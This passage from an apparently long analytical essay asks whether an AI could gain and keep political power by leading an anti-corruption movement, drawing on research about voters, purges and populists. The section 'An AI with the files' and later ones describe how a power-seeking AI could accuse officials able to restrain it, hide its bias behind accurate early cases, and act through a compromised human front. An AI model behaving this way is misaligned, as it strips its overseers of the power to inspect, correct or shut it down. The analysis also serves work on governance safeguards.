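The AI in the opening hypothetical started by publishing accurate audits. Chong, De La O and colleagues tested something similar in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, an experiment in 12 Mexican municipalities before the 2009 local elections. They randomly chose 150 of 2,360 voting precincts to receive leaflets based on federal audits of a fund for public services. The leaflets showed the share of mayors' spending from the fund that involved fraud, fake receipts or other irregularities. Another 300 precincts received leaflets about the same fund that didn't mention corruption.

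The corruption leaflets lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52 percent. As a share of registered voters, support for the mayor's party fell by 0.4 points and support for its challengers by 0.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Where the leaflets showed that more than two-thirds of the money had involved irregularities, turnout fell by 7 points and support for challengers by 4.5. Challengers did especially badly if they came from the state legislatures, whose members had a poor reputation. Chong and colleagues suggest that voters took one mayor's corruption as evidence about politicians in general.

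All these challengers came from party offices or legislatures, so the experiment could not show how people would have voted with a real outsider on the ballot. Some might have voted for one instead of staying at home. The leaflets made people less likely to identify with the mayor's party but no more likely to identify with another. This left more voters without a party, and an outsider could have appealed to them.

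Even these modest effects don't appear reliably elsewhere. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined six coordinated experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with 24,007 observations. Voters received information about their politicians shortly before an election, sometimes about misused money and sometimes about matters such as attendance in parliament. When the news was worse than they had expected, support for the incumbent rose by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With a sample this large, the experiments would probably have detected a shift of 5 percentage points.

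People say they would punish corrupt candidates much more than they do in real elections. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) reviews many experiments on how voters respond to information about corruption. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points when researchers asked survey respondents how they would vote, but nothing on average in real elections. An AI's backers could easily mistake the survey results for a forecast.

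But leaflets are a weak test of what a national scandal can do. A leaflet arrives once, and the recipient may throw it away. Clean Hands dominated the news for two years, put famous politicians in court and destroyed the parties that people would otherwise have voted for. Evidence from Brazil also suggests that official audits can hurt incumbents. Chong and colleagues cite a comparison of mayors randomly chosen for audit before the 2004 election with mayors audited afterward, which found that exposing corruption reduced incumbents' votes. An AI would therefore be unlikely to build a movement by publishing good audits unless prosecutors, journalists and resigning ministers turned the findings into a national crisis.

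### Outsider, opposition or nobody

Even a national crisis may bring the existing opposition to power rather than an outsider. In 2016 a bribery scandal in South Korea led to huge street protests, and the Constitutional Court removed President Park Geun-hye the following March. Voters replaced her with Moon Jae-in, the candidate of the main opposition party, whom she had beaten in 2012. The scandal had not implicated his party, so Park's opponents did not need an outsider.

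In Brazil and Guatemala, by contrast, investigators had also implicated the politicians who might have expected to take over. Italy had a less tainted opposition, but millions of former Christian Democrats would not support it. Outsiders therefore seem to do best when a scandal leaves many voters with no established party they can accept. If there is no credible outsider either, people may stay home, as in the Mexican experiment, or spoil their ballots, as many Guatemalans did in 2023. The pattern is tentative, since Italy, Brazil and Guatemala are well-known cases largely because outsiders won there.

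### How long the loyalty lasts

Distrust from a scandal can outlast the politicians who first benefit from it. Aassve and colleagues used a 2017 survey of 1,442 Italians to compare people born in 1975 or 1976, who first voted in the 1994 election at the height of Clean Hands, with everyone else. More than two decades later, these first-time voters' trust in the government was 0.8 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and their trust in parliament was 0.5 points lower. In a follow-up survey after the 2018 election, they were 9 percentage points more likely than others to have voted for a populist party.

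The group contained only about 88 people, fewer than 70 of whom answered the follow-up, so the size of the effect on voting is very uncertain. The group leaned toward the right-wing League in the north and the Five Star Movement in the south, but was no more likely than other Italians to vote for Berlusconi's party. It had not especially favored the League in the mid-1990s. This pattern suggests that these voters kept their distrust for a generation without attaching it to one party, so an AI could draw on the memory of a scandal that ended long before the AI existed.

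Berlusconi built a lasting following. His first government fell within a year and he lost the 1996 election, but he won again in 2001 and 2008. Bolsonaro lost in 2022 with 49 percent of the vote, and still had millions of supporters when he later stood trial for plotting a coup. The constitution barred Morales from running again. By the end of his term he had turned against the anti-corruption commission whose work had opened the way for his election, and in 2019 his party's presidential candidate won about 4 percent of the vote.

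Berlusconi offered his supporters protection from the left and had his own television networks to reach them. Bolsonaro appealed to religious conservatives and to voters afraid of crime. Morales offered little beyond having no record in office, and he lost that advantage once he governed. An AI might keep its reputation for honesty longer than Morales did, since it has no use for bribes. But Berlusconi and Bolsonaro kept many of their supporters while under criminal investigation, which suggests that those supporters stayed for reasons other than a reputation for honesty.

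## Anti-corruption campaigns that concentrate power

According to premise 4, popular support would give an AI real authority. But even a popular leader faces judges, prosecutors and legislators who can refuse to cooperate. An anti-corruption campaign can help a leader overcome their resistance because it supplies lawful grounds for dismissing almost anyone, often with public approval.

### How a clean-up becomes a purge

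The method works best where corruption is common. Wedeman (2025), in *Xi Jinping's Corruption Quagmire*, calculated that senior Chinese officials caught for corruption had been corrupt for an average of 17 years before investigators caught them. In a system like this, many guilty people are in office at any time, and whoever controls the investigators can choose which of them to charge and when, a practice known as selective prosecution. Every charge may be true, but guilt doesn't explain why one official is on trial and an equally guilty colleague is not.

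Each conviction also creates a vacancy, which the leader can fill with someone loyal, whether or not that person is honest. Wedeman looked at 210 Chinese officials who rose to senior rank after 2013 and later faced corruption charges, and found that 134 were already corrupt when the party promoted them. He reads this as a sign that Xi Jinping's control is weaker than it looks. But a leader who knew about an appointee's bribes would have leverage over that person.

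Finally, people who object to the campaign start to look guilty themselves. A judge who acquits a suspect may seem to be protecting a friend. Arab Center Washington DC's *Repression and Judicial Struggles in Kais Saied's Tunisia* describes judges who convict the president's critics mostly because they fear he will declare them "enemies of the state" if they acquit.

### Two elected presidents

Kais Saied, a law professor with no party, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 with about 73 percent of the runoff vote. CIVICUS's *Tunisia's demolished democracy* calls that presidential race the country's last truly competitive election. On July 25, 2021, Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament and, according to Inkyfada's *Under Kais Saied's shadow*, announced that he was head of the public prosecution. The constitution allowed emergency measures but required parliament to stay in session.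 Crowds celebrated anyway, soldiers blocked the parliament building and officials obeyed. Saied therefore had effective authority before he formalized it in a decree that September and a new constitution in 2022.

Then, in 2022, he dissolved the council that oversaw judges. That June he gave himself the power to dismiss judges, and within hours he sacked 57, accusing them of corruption and other crimes. Trends MENA noted that the official gazette printed their names but not the reasons. An administrative court overturned 46 of the dismissals, but the government opened criminal proceedings against the judges and did not reinstate them. Trends MENA cites a lawyer who told reporters that the ruling did not help judges who faced such proceedings.

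The enthusiasm of 2021 did not carry over to the 2022 parliamentary election, where first-round turnout was 9 percent, according to Euronews (2026). By then Saied no longer depended on popular support. He won a second term in 2024 with his main rivals in prison or off the ballot. Prosecutors now rely more on conspiracy and security charges than on corruption ones. TIMEP (2026) describes one mass trial of 40 politicians, lawyers and business figures, and reports that the president of an anti-racism group received an eight-year sentence in March 2026.

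Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019 with the slogan that there is enough money when nobody steals. His party won a large majority in the 2021 legislative election after campaigning mainly on a promise of "house cleaning", according to I-CONnect's *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*. On May 1, its first day in session, the new assembly removed all five constitutional judges and the attorney general, Raúl Melara. According to Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo's *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*, each vote passed with the support of 64 of the 84 members, and the replacement judges were loyal to Bukele.

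Melara had 17 open investigations into the government's pandemic purchases, according to Global Voices (2021). WOLA (2021), a human rights organization, adds that he was investigating several of Bukele's ministers for corruption. The house cleaning thus removed the official who was investigating corruption in the president's own government. A month later, the government ended its agreement with an international anti-corruption commission that Bukele had invited in.

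The new judges soon ruled that Bukele could run again, although the constitution barred consecutive terms, and he won easily in 2024. In 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term to six years. Salvadorans vote next on February 28, 2027, according to Prensa Libre's *Elecciones en El Salvador 2027* (2026). The authorities have accepted Bukele's candidacy for a third term, according to El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder en El Salvador* (2026). *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition* (Colón and Ramazzini, 2026) found only two challengers, whose parties together could expect less than 3 percent of the vote.

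Both leaders turned popular support into authority. Bukele's voters gave his party enough seats to replace the judges in a way that was lawful in form, if not in substance. Saied had no party in parliament and relied on soldiers and officials to go along with him. An AI could copy Bukele only through a human front with a party, and Saied only if soldiers would obey it or its front. Campaigning against corruption explains only part of Bukele's later strength, since much of his popularity comes from the fall in murders after mass arrests of suspected gang members. Bukele and Saied succeeded, but other elected populists have tried to remove such checks and failed.

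### Two rulers who never faced a free election

Mohammed bin Salman and Xi Jinping did not need voters to gain power, so their campaigns are weaker evidence for premise 4. The campaigns show how a ruler who already has authority can use anti-corruption efforts to get more.

In June 2017 Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince of Saudi Arabia. That summer, according to a Human Rights Watch timeline, the kingdom reorganized its prosecution service and state security agency under the royal court. On the evening of November 4, a royal decree created an anti-corruption committee headed by the crown prince. A Saudi-owned channel reported arrests later that evening (Human Rights Watch 2018). The authorities held many of the detainees, including princes and ministers, at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. One detainee, Prince Mutaib bin Abdullah, lost command that day of the National Guard, the last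 major armed force outside the crown prince's control.

The royal court later said that it had summoned 381 people and recovered more than 400 billion riyals, about $107 billion. According to figures relayed by Human Rights Watch (2019), 87 people settled, the authorities refused to settle with 56 who faced other criminal charges, and eight who declined to settle were referred to the public prosecutor. Detainees handed over assets in exchange for their release, and no open trial tested the evidence behind the settlements. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites a New York Times report that physical abuse had put at least 17 detainees in the hospital. Some of the princes and businessmen may well have been corrupt, but outsiders cannot tell which. More mass arrests followed in 2020, and the crown prince became prime minister in 2022.

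Xi's campaign has lasted much longer. It began soon after he became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012, and by October 2026 the party's discipline bodies had punished 7.9 million people, according to the official total in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). It is still growing. Investigators opened cases against 115 officials of provincial or ministerial rank or above in 2025, 42 more than the year before, according to Cao's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (2026). They opened another 30 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 13 a year earlier, Caixin (2026) reports.

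In late October 2026 the party confirmed the expulsion of 33 more senior figures, including Zhang Youxia, once its highest-ranking general. According to *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026), that left two of the seven seats filled on the commission that runs the armed forces. Xi holds one, and Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purge of the military, holds the other. *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) describes Zhang Shengmin's promotion to the Politburo.

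### Corruption and faction in the Chinese campaign

*Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) covers more than 1,000 officials brought down by Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign between 2012 and 2015. It finds evidence that investigators chose targets both for corruption and for belonging to the wrong faction.

To check whether the campaign punished real corruption, they used a World Bank survey from 2012, just before the campaign, in which 2,700 private firms in 23 cities rated obstacles to doing business. The campaign later brought down more officials in the cities where firms had complained more about corruption. City leaders who had been promoted despite slow economic growth and no obvious qualifications were also more likely to be investigated, which suggests that some had bought their posts. Investigators charged relatively few associates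 of Bo Xilai, whom many saw as Xi's main rival, although a leader bent on destroying his rivals would presumably have started with them.

To check for favoritism, Lorentzen and Lu listed the 322 people who sat on the top party committees of China's provinces in 2012. Investigators charged 27 of them. None of the 27 came from Xi's home province or had studied or worked with him. If such ties had made no difference, this would have happened by chance about 3.4 percent of the time. Ties to the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee gave no protection.

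Griffin, Liu and Shu (2022), in *Is the Chinese Anticorruption Campaign Authentic?*, found a similar mixture among company executives. Investigators were more likely to target badly governed firms, but less likely to target executives who had attended the same university as current central leaders. Entertainment spending and chief executives' pay fell, but they saw little sign that corporate corruption had fallen much overall.

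Wedeman, in *Corruption, Faction, and Succession*, doubts that Xi started the campaign in order to defeat his rivals, since the most dangerous ones were already in trouble. Bo was under arrest before Xi took office, and Ling Jihua, a powerful aide to the previous leader, had lost standing after his son died in a Ferrari crash. This is a good argument about Xi's motives in 2012, but a campaign can concentrate power whatever its original purpose. Being close to Xi also stopped being safe, since the campaign reached Zhang Youxia, whom many observers had considered his ally. Pei (2025), in *From Purge to Control*, suggests that the campaign's emphasis may have shifted from removing enemies to keeping the whole party obedient.

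The best reading of these studies is that investigators mostly charged guilty people and spared some others for political reasons. Checking the evidence against each defendant would not reveal this favoritism. Lorentzen and Lu could detect it only because they had a list of everyone who might have been charged.

### Three questions about a clean-up

Some campaigns have reduced corruption without concentrating power in one person. In 1973 a senior Hong Kong police officer, Peter Godber, fled to Britain while under investigation for unexplained wealth. The colonial governor responded by setting up the Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974, separate from the police. The commission investigated, the attorney general decided whether to prosecute, and independent courts tried the cases. The governor was unelected, so whether a campaign's leader was elected is not enough to tell if the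 campaign will concentrate power.

After angry police officers stormed the commission's offices in 1977, the governor granted a partial amnesty for older offenses. Many corrupt officers escaped punishment, but the amnesty also removed many old crimes that a later leader could have used selectively against people.

Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors charged politicians from all the main parties, including a sitting prime minister, Victor Ponta, whom the courts acquitted. Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party, went to prison in 2019. Critics objected, with some reason, to the prosecutors' secret cooperation with the intelligence service. The government forced out the prosecutors' chief, Laura Codruța Kövesi, in 2018, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that her removal had violated her rights.

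These two clean-ups differ from the other four in who picks the targets, whether the picker can become a target, and who hears appeals.

| Campaign | Who picks the targets? | Can the picker be a target? | Who hears appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Party investigators under Xi | The investigators can, but Xi can't | Courts under party control |
| Saudi Arabia | A committee under the crown prince | No | Nobody independent of the royal court |
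| Tunisia | Prosecutors under the president | Not in practice | Judges whom the president can dismiss |
| El Salvador | An attorney general chosen by the president's party | Not in practice since May 2021 | Judges chosen by the president's party |
| Hong Kong | A commission, with a separate prosecutor | Yes | Independent courts |
| Romania | Specialized prosecutors | Yes | Independent courts |

The second question needs the most care. Yang (2026) reports that China's discipline bodies opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff in 2025, but such cases only make the staff answerable to Xi and place no check on Xi himself. Hong Kong's commission reported to the territory's leader and still brought charges against a former leader, Donald Tsang. A jury convicted him in 2017, and the top court quashed the conviction in 2019. This kind of accountability can also be abused. After Kövesi lost her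 post, a new unit for investigating magistrates opened a criminal case against her that looked a lot like revenge.

### An AI with the files

Suppose the invented country's government gives its AI access to tax, bank and procurement records and the power to name suspects. This would go well beyond the procurement role of Albania's AI minister.

An AI that chose which files to send to a human prosecutor would pick the targets, even if the prosecutor had to approve each name. The prosecutor would see the files the AI sent, but not those of equally guilty people it had left out. To find the omissions, auditors who don't rely on the AI would have to check a random sample of the people it had cleared.

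Nobody can put an AI on trial, so the second question for an AI is whether someone can inspect, suspend and replace it without its consent. Regulators, engineers and ministers would have that power, but the AI would hold their tax records too. It could accuse them of corruption before they acted, much as Bukele's assembly dismissed Melara while his investigations were still open. Judges hearing appeals would need the original records, their own experts and assurance that they would not be accused next for acquitting someone.

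An honest AI auditor and a power-seeking one could look the same for a long time. Suppose that 100 senior officials are guilty of something, and 20 of them are in a position to restrain the AI. An honest auditor that named guilty officials at random would include about two of those 20 in its first ten names. A power-seeking auditor might include four. All ten officials would be guilty in either case, and the honest auditor would include four or more about 11 percent of the time by chance. If the power-seeking auditor kept to that rate, it would have named all 20 by its fiftieth name. The bias would then be unmistakable, since random selection would produce that result less than once in ten million tries, but nobody in a position to restrain the AI would be left in office.

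Real cases would be harder to interpret, because corrupt officials have their own reasons to fight an honest auditor. Even an honest AI would therefore end up accusing a disproportionate number of its opponents, as its supporters could correctly point out. A power-seeking AI would have good reason to bring only accurate and even-handed cases early on, to earn the trust it needed, so its early record would be weak evidence about its goals. A government can answer the three questions before it hands over the files, without knowing those goals.

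## How well institutions have held elected populists

According to premise 5, institutions would neither stop an AI that had gained authority nor take that authority back. No AI has tested this, but elected populists have tested many of the same institutions, and in most cases democracy survived.

Leaders who destroy a democracy now tend to do it gradually, and rarely suspend the constitution overnight. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one. Each change passes a vote or is decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can say that the people wanted it.

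Rafael Correa, who became president of Ecuador in 2007, warned that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power". That year 82 percent of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the new legislature, and in 2015 lawmakers abolished presidential term limits.

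Correa appealed directly to voters, bypassing the legislators. A volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS, 2024) lists two other ways executives expand their power. A ruling party can capture the legislature, as Viktor Orbán's did in Hungary, or a leader can seize new powers, as Kais Saied did in Tunisia.

### What each check needs

Courts can annul a decree, disqualify a candidate or imprison a former leader, but they need someone to bring a case, judges whom the leader can't replace, and officials who will carry out the ruling. Populists therefore often start with appointments. Bermeo recounts how a 2010 referendum in Turkey let the president name 14 of the 17 constitutional judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over judicial discipline, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

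A legislature can refuse laws, money and constitutional amendments, and can often remove the leader, but only if the leader doesn't control the majority. When Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced in December 2022 that he was dissolving Congress, its members removed him within hours and the police arrested him. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) studied 16 countries and identified three main causes of democratic decline: leaders' control of the legislature, polarization, and the small size of each step, which leaves opponents divided over when to resist.

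In a federation, states or provinces can decline to carry out national policies and can give opposition politicians somewhere to govern. To do this, they need their own revenue, police and legal powers that the national government cannot withdraw.

Election bodies can ensure that votes are counted accurately, and some can ban candidates. They need members the leader didn't choose and a count quick and open enough to withstand a loser's complaints.

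Parties can deny a leader the nomination or, in a parliamentary system, replace a prime minister between elections. This requires politicians whose careers would survive the leader's fall, so a populist whose party consists of personal loyalists is less likely to be removed this way. Igor Matovič became prime minister of Slovakia in 2020 after campaigning against corruption. A year later, his coalition partners forced him to resign over a secret purchase of Russian vaccines.

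### How often the checks fail

Weyland (2024), in *Why Democracy Survives Populism*, counted 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020. Seven of them, or 17.5 percent, led to authoritarian rule.

Weyland's *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* explains why the number is so low. A populist can destroy democracy only if institutions are already weak and an unusual opportunity brings the leader overwhelming support. The two have come together in three ways:

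- In Hungary and Turkey, an economic collapse had discredited the older parties. The populists won large parliamentary majorities, and a parliamentary system put few obstacles in their way.
- In Peru under Alberto Fujimori and El Salvador under Nayib Bukele, presidents were used to bending the rules. Both men took office during an economic crisis and a public safety crisis, and won great popularity by easing them.
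- In Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador, institutions were so unstable that a leader didn't need to solve a crisis. Income from oil and gas paid for benefits that kept voters loyal.

Weyland scored each country's institutions as they stood before the populist won, so that the outcome wouldn't influence the score. Hindsight is harder to avoid when judging a populist's opportunities. Someone who knew only about Brazil's recession and murder rate might have expected Jair Bolsonaro to follow Fujimori's path.

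An AI could also create an opportunity that isn't on Weyland's list. If it made an economy grow very quickly, the government could hand out the proceeds much as Venezuela's did with oil money.

Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk used a broader measure of harm in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018). They searched academic journals and then consulted experts to identify 46 populist leaders or parties that had governed 33 democracies since 1990. Their main measure was the Polity score, which rates countries from -10 to 10, and they counted a fall of even one point as backsliding. By that standard, 23 percent of populists damaged democracy, compared with 6 percent of other elected leaders.

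Part of this gap exists because populists stayed in office longer, for an average of six and a half years compared with three for other leaders. Per year in office, the rates are about 3.5 percent for populists and 2 percent for other leaders, which shrinks the difference from about fourfold to less than twofold. This correction may go too far, since some populists stay longer because they have tilted the elections. The damage also grows with time. Four years of populist rule were associated with a 14 percent drop in the democracy score relative to the average, and eight years with a 29 percent drop.

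Cole and Schofer (2023) reached the most worrying conclusion in *Destroying Democracy for the People*, finding "rapid and severe erosion" of democratic institutions under populists of both left and right. Elections became less fair, courts and legislatures grew weaker, and the press came under attack. The study compared each country with itself between 1990 and 2017, to rule out lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, as the cause. Left-wing populists also reduced inequality, as they had promised, so their supporters could see real benefits while the checks on their leaders weakened.

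Weyland objects that Cole and Schofer call the effects substantial without making clear how large they are. The studies are also hard to compare, because Cole and Schofer measured average changes and Weyland counted only democracies that broke down.

### Why the rates differ

The choice of measure matters even within one study. Using ratings from the research organization Freedom House, the Tony Blair Institute found that 15 of 45 populist governments had significantly reduced political rights and civil liberties. That is 33 percent, compared with 23 percent under a different measure. The rate was 38 percent for right-wing populists and 33 percent for left-wing ones, but the difference means little because the groups included only 13 and 15 governments.

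Researchers also disagree about who counts as a populist. Cole and Schofer combined three databases that named 53 populists in total. Only 32 appeared in at least two of them, and 15 in all three. Their final list includes Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, whom Weyland does not consider a populist. Weyland also leaves out breakdowns that populists didn't cause. *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism* (Weyland, 2022) excludes Honduras in 2009 because the army overthrew the populist president there.

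A study's end date can change how it classifies a country. Hungary's Polity score had not fallen by 2017, after seven years of Orbán's government, but Weyland counts Hungary among the seven breakdowns. Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026, so a study that ended now might record a breakdown that voters later reversed.

Most of these ratings also depend on expert judgment, as Little and Meng point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, and experts may become gloomier about democracy in general. *From Populist to Dictator*, a research project at SCRIPTS in Berlin, is instead building an index of specific illiberal actions by populists in 60 countries.

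Milder failures also matter for premise 5. Kaufman (2025) notes that counts of outright collapse miss a much larger number of cases in which democracy weakens but survives. An AI could protect itself without abolishing elections, since it might need only a friendly regulator and a prosecutor who didn't investigate it. A rate of 17.5 percent therefore probably understates how often institutions would fail in ways that mattered to the AI.

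### Brazil and Hungary

Brazil's courts, Congress, and state and local governments all resisted Bolsonaro. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that governors and mayors could impose their own pandemic restrictions, which he opposed. In 2021 the lower house rejected his amendment to add printed records to Brazil's electronic voting, which received 229 of the 308 votes it needed. He also belonged to no party for two years of his term. When he lost the 2022 election, the electoral court announced the result that evening and the leaders of Congress accepted it.

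Prosecutors alleged that Bolsonaro then sought military support for a decree to overturn the result. The commanders of the army and air force testified that they had refused. In 2023 the electoral court barred him from office until 2030. Two years later, a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict him of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. He began serving the sentence in November 2025.

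Many observers regard the case against Bolsonaro as a democracy successfully defending itself. His supporters call it persecution, and some of his opponents also worry about the court's power. Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who oversaw the case, was an alleged target of the plotters. The dissenting justice, Luiz Fux, argued that the court had no jurisdiction. A court strong enough to restrain a president may have few checks on its own power. An AI's supporters could make the same complaint about any judge who ruled against it.

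Orbán faced much less resistance. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite Hungary's constitution on its own. Fidesz narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, appointed allies to it and changed the electoral system in ways that favored the largest party. In 2014 it won 45 percent of the vote but kept its two-thirds majority.

Sixteen years after Orbán's victory, the same system worked against him. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, had broken with the party in 2024 and united most of the opposition by campaigning against corruption. His party won the 2026 election with enough seats to amend the constitution.

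Researchers can draw opposite lessons from Orbán's defeat. In *Prof. Corrales*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS), the political scientist Javier Corrales argues that voters can still remove leaders who erode democracy, even in heavily manipulated elections. But it took Hungarians four elections to do so, and Orbán's appointees remained in office. In June 2026, after a Constitutional Court decision, Magyar declared that the "deep state" had rebelled, as Czinkóczi (2026) reported in *Magyar Péter*. He demanded that President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected, leave at once.

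Parliament then ended Sulyok's term by constitutional amendment. He signed it in July, saying he had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). Orbán spoke of tyranny, while the new government spoke of a fresh start (Pester Lloyd, *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung*, 2026). Jaraczewski considers the removal of Sulyok and of the Constitutional Court's president, Péter Polt, dangerous but necessary (*Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, 2026).

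A reformer and a would-be autocrat may both begin by dismissing judges, so it matters who chooses the replacements. *Itt az alaptörvény-módosítás, mellyel Sulyok Tamást eltávolítaná a kormány* (Serdült, 2026) describes a Hungarian government proposal under which judges would decide whether the head of the supreme court stayed, and an age limit would apply to the Constitutional Court. Removing an AI's human appointees could require similar measures, and the AI's supporters would have similar grounds to call them a purge.

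### The United States since January 2025

Before Donald Trump's second term, Weyland considered American democracy "very safe" because the constitution is hard to amend, the country is rich, and Democrats rejected Trump as strongly as Republicans supported him. Chávez and Fujimori had 70 to 80 percent public support at their peak, while Trump never reached 50 percent in his first term. The political scientists Matías López and Juan Pablo Luna replied that inequality and traditional values made the country more vulnerable than Weyland thought. Weyland answered that they had misclassified the United States on both counts and had ignored wealth, which has the best record of protecting democracies.

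In *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2025) argue that the United States became a competitive authoritarian state in 2025. In such a state, parties still compete in elections, but the government routinely uses its power to punish critics and disadvantage the opposition. They conclude that the country's wealth and strong constitution were not enough to prevent the change.

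In *Trump's Attack on Democracy Is Faltering*, Jurecic agrees that Trump prosecuted political enemies and ignored legal limits, but argues that institutions and civil society were still restraining him after a year. The administration rejects both accounts. In its view, voters chose a president to control the executive branch, and unelected officials and judges have obstructed him. It also says the real abuse of the justice system was the prosecution of Trump before he returned to office.

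The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against Donald Trump. In June 2025 it limited individual judges' power to block a policy nationwide. That December it refused to let him deploy the National Guard around Chicago over the state's objections. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency law did not authorize his tariffs, and he announced new ones under a different law the same day.

States run American elections, so a president can't take over the count by appointing a national election body. Federal judges blocked an order from Trump that would have required proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form. He had more success persuading Republican states to redraw congressional districts in their party's favor. Texas did so, but Indiana's Senate refused in December 2025 despite its large Republican majority. California redrew its own districts to help Democrats. Federalism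 limited what the president could do, but it also gave both parties more opportunities to tilt elections.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a government by what it attempts or by what courts, states and voters let stand. Kaufman (2026), in *Democratic Resilience in the United States in the Second Trump Presidency*, compares the United States with countries where backsliding stopped and democratic leaders returned to power. The United States may yet join them, but Weyland's earlier confidence looks too strong given the country's record since 2025.

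### Which checks reach an AI

Impeachment, term limits and prosecution all act on a person. If an AI governs through a human front, these measures may remove the front and leave the AI in place.

Populists took office 47 times between 1990 and 2014, according to the Tony Blair Institute. Eight of these periods in power ended in defeat at a free election, eight at a term limit, and 11 in a forced resignation or impeachment. Another 14 had not ended by late 2018. If an AI had stood behind each of these leaders, only the eight election defeats would reliably have put its opponents in charge of it. After a term limit or a resignation, the leader's own party may choose a successor who could keep the AI.

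Thailand's army overthrew Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, and he spent most of the next 17 years abroad. His allies kept returning to government, even though courts dissolved parties linked to him and removed several allied prime ministers, including his sister in 2014 and his daughter in 2025.

But a front can also turn against whoever is behind them. Correa chose Lenín Moreno to succeed him in Ecuador in 2017 and expected to keep his influence. Moreno broke with him and held a referendum that restored term limits, which kept Correa from returning to the presidency. A front who holds formal authority could break with an AI in the same way, unless the AI had made itself indispensable or had damaging information about the front.

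A capable AI might also avoid the mistakes that have brought down human populists. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived an attack by their own leaders with similar ones that didn't. In the democracies that survived, leaders lost their positions through serious policy blunders and miscalculations. If those errors mattered more than strong institutions did, democracies' survival rates under human populists are too optimistic a guide to how they would fare under an AI.

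In some respects an AI is easier to stop than a president. It needs data centers, electricity, contracts and people to operate it, and a court or government has power over all of these. A judge also needs much less evidence to suspend software than to imprison a politician. In 2020 a Dutch court halted SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The ruling did not require proof of harmful intent.

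Courts can also pressure a foreign company. In August 2024 Moraes ordered Brazilian internet providers to block the social network X, which had refused to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. X called the orders censorship, but it complied and paid its fines, and service resumed within six weeks.

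The order worked because Brazil's telecoms regulator and internet providers carried it out. In the invented country where the AI runs procurement, the government refuses to switch the system off, so a court would have to persuade the operator or the owners of the data centers to act without the government. If the servers were abroad, the court could only block access to them. Another country's government could shut them down, though the AI's supporters would call that foreign interference. Copies of the system might also be running elsewhere.

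Officials may hesitate to obey such a court order if salaries, hospital supplies and tax collection depend on the AI. A country could obey the court and still pay its nurses if it kept a second system and staff who knew how to use it. Federations have some advantage because states that never adopted the national AI would still have working administrations.

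## The Five Star Movement and parties run through a platform

Italy's Five Star Movement campaigned against the entire political class and became the country's largest party. At the time, its members chose candidates, approved coalitions and expelled dissidents on a website that a private association ran and the party didn't own. No AI has led a populist movement, and the Five Star Movement is the closest human precedent for an AI that directs an anti-elite movement through the software its supporters use.

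### From a blog to government

In 2005 the comedian Beppe Grillo started a blog where he attacked corrupt politicians and large companies. Casaleggio Associati, a Milan internet consultancy, built and managed the blog, and its head, Gianroberto Casaleggio, became Grillo's political partner. Readers organized local groups through the website Meetup, and in 2007 they held rallies across Italy for a law barring people with criminal convictions from parliament. The two men founded the Five Star Movement in 2009, with Grillo drawing the crowds and Casaleggio supplying the strategy and software.

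The movement won 25.6 percent of the vote for the lower house in 2013, its first national election, although Grillo did not stand. In 2018 it won 32.7 percent, more than any other party, and formed a government with the right-wing League under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor who had never held elected office. When that coalition broke up in 2019, Conte stayed on as prime minister with the support of the center-left Democratic Party, which Five Star had denounced for years. In 2021 the movement joined a broad coalition under Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Its share of the vote fell to 15.4 percent in 2022.

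### Who set the questions

The movement's voting platform, Rousseau, opened in 2016 and replaced several earlier systems. Italian citizens could join for free by uploading an identity document, and the members' votes bound the party. Gianroberto Casaleggio died in April 2016, and his son Davide took over the firm and led the association that ran Rousseau. The firm and the association shared an office.

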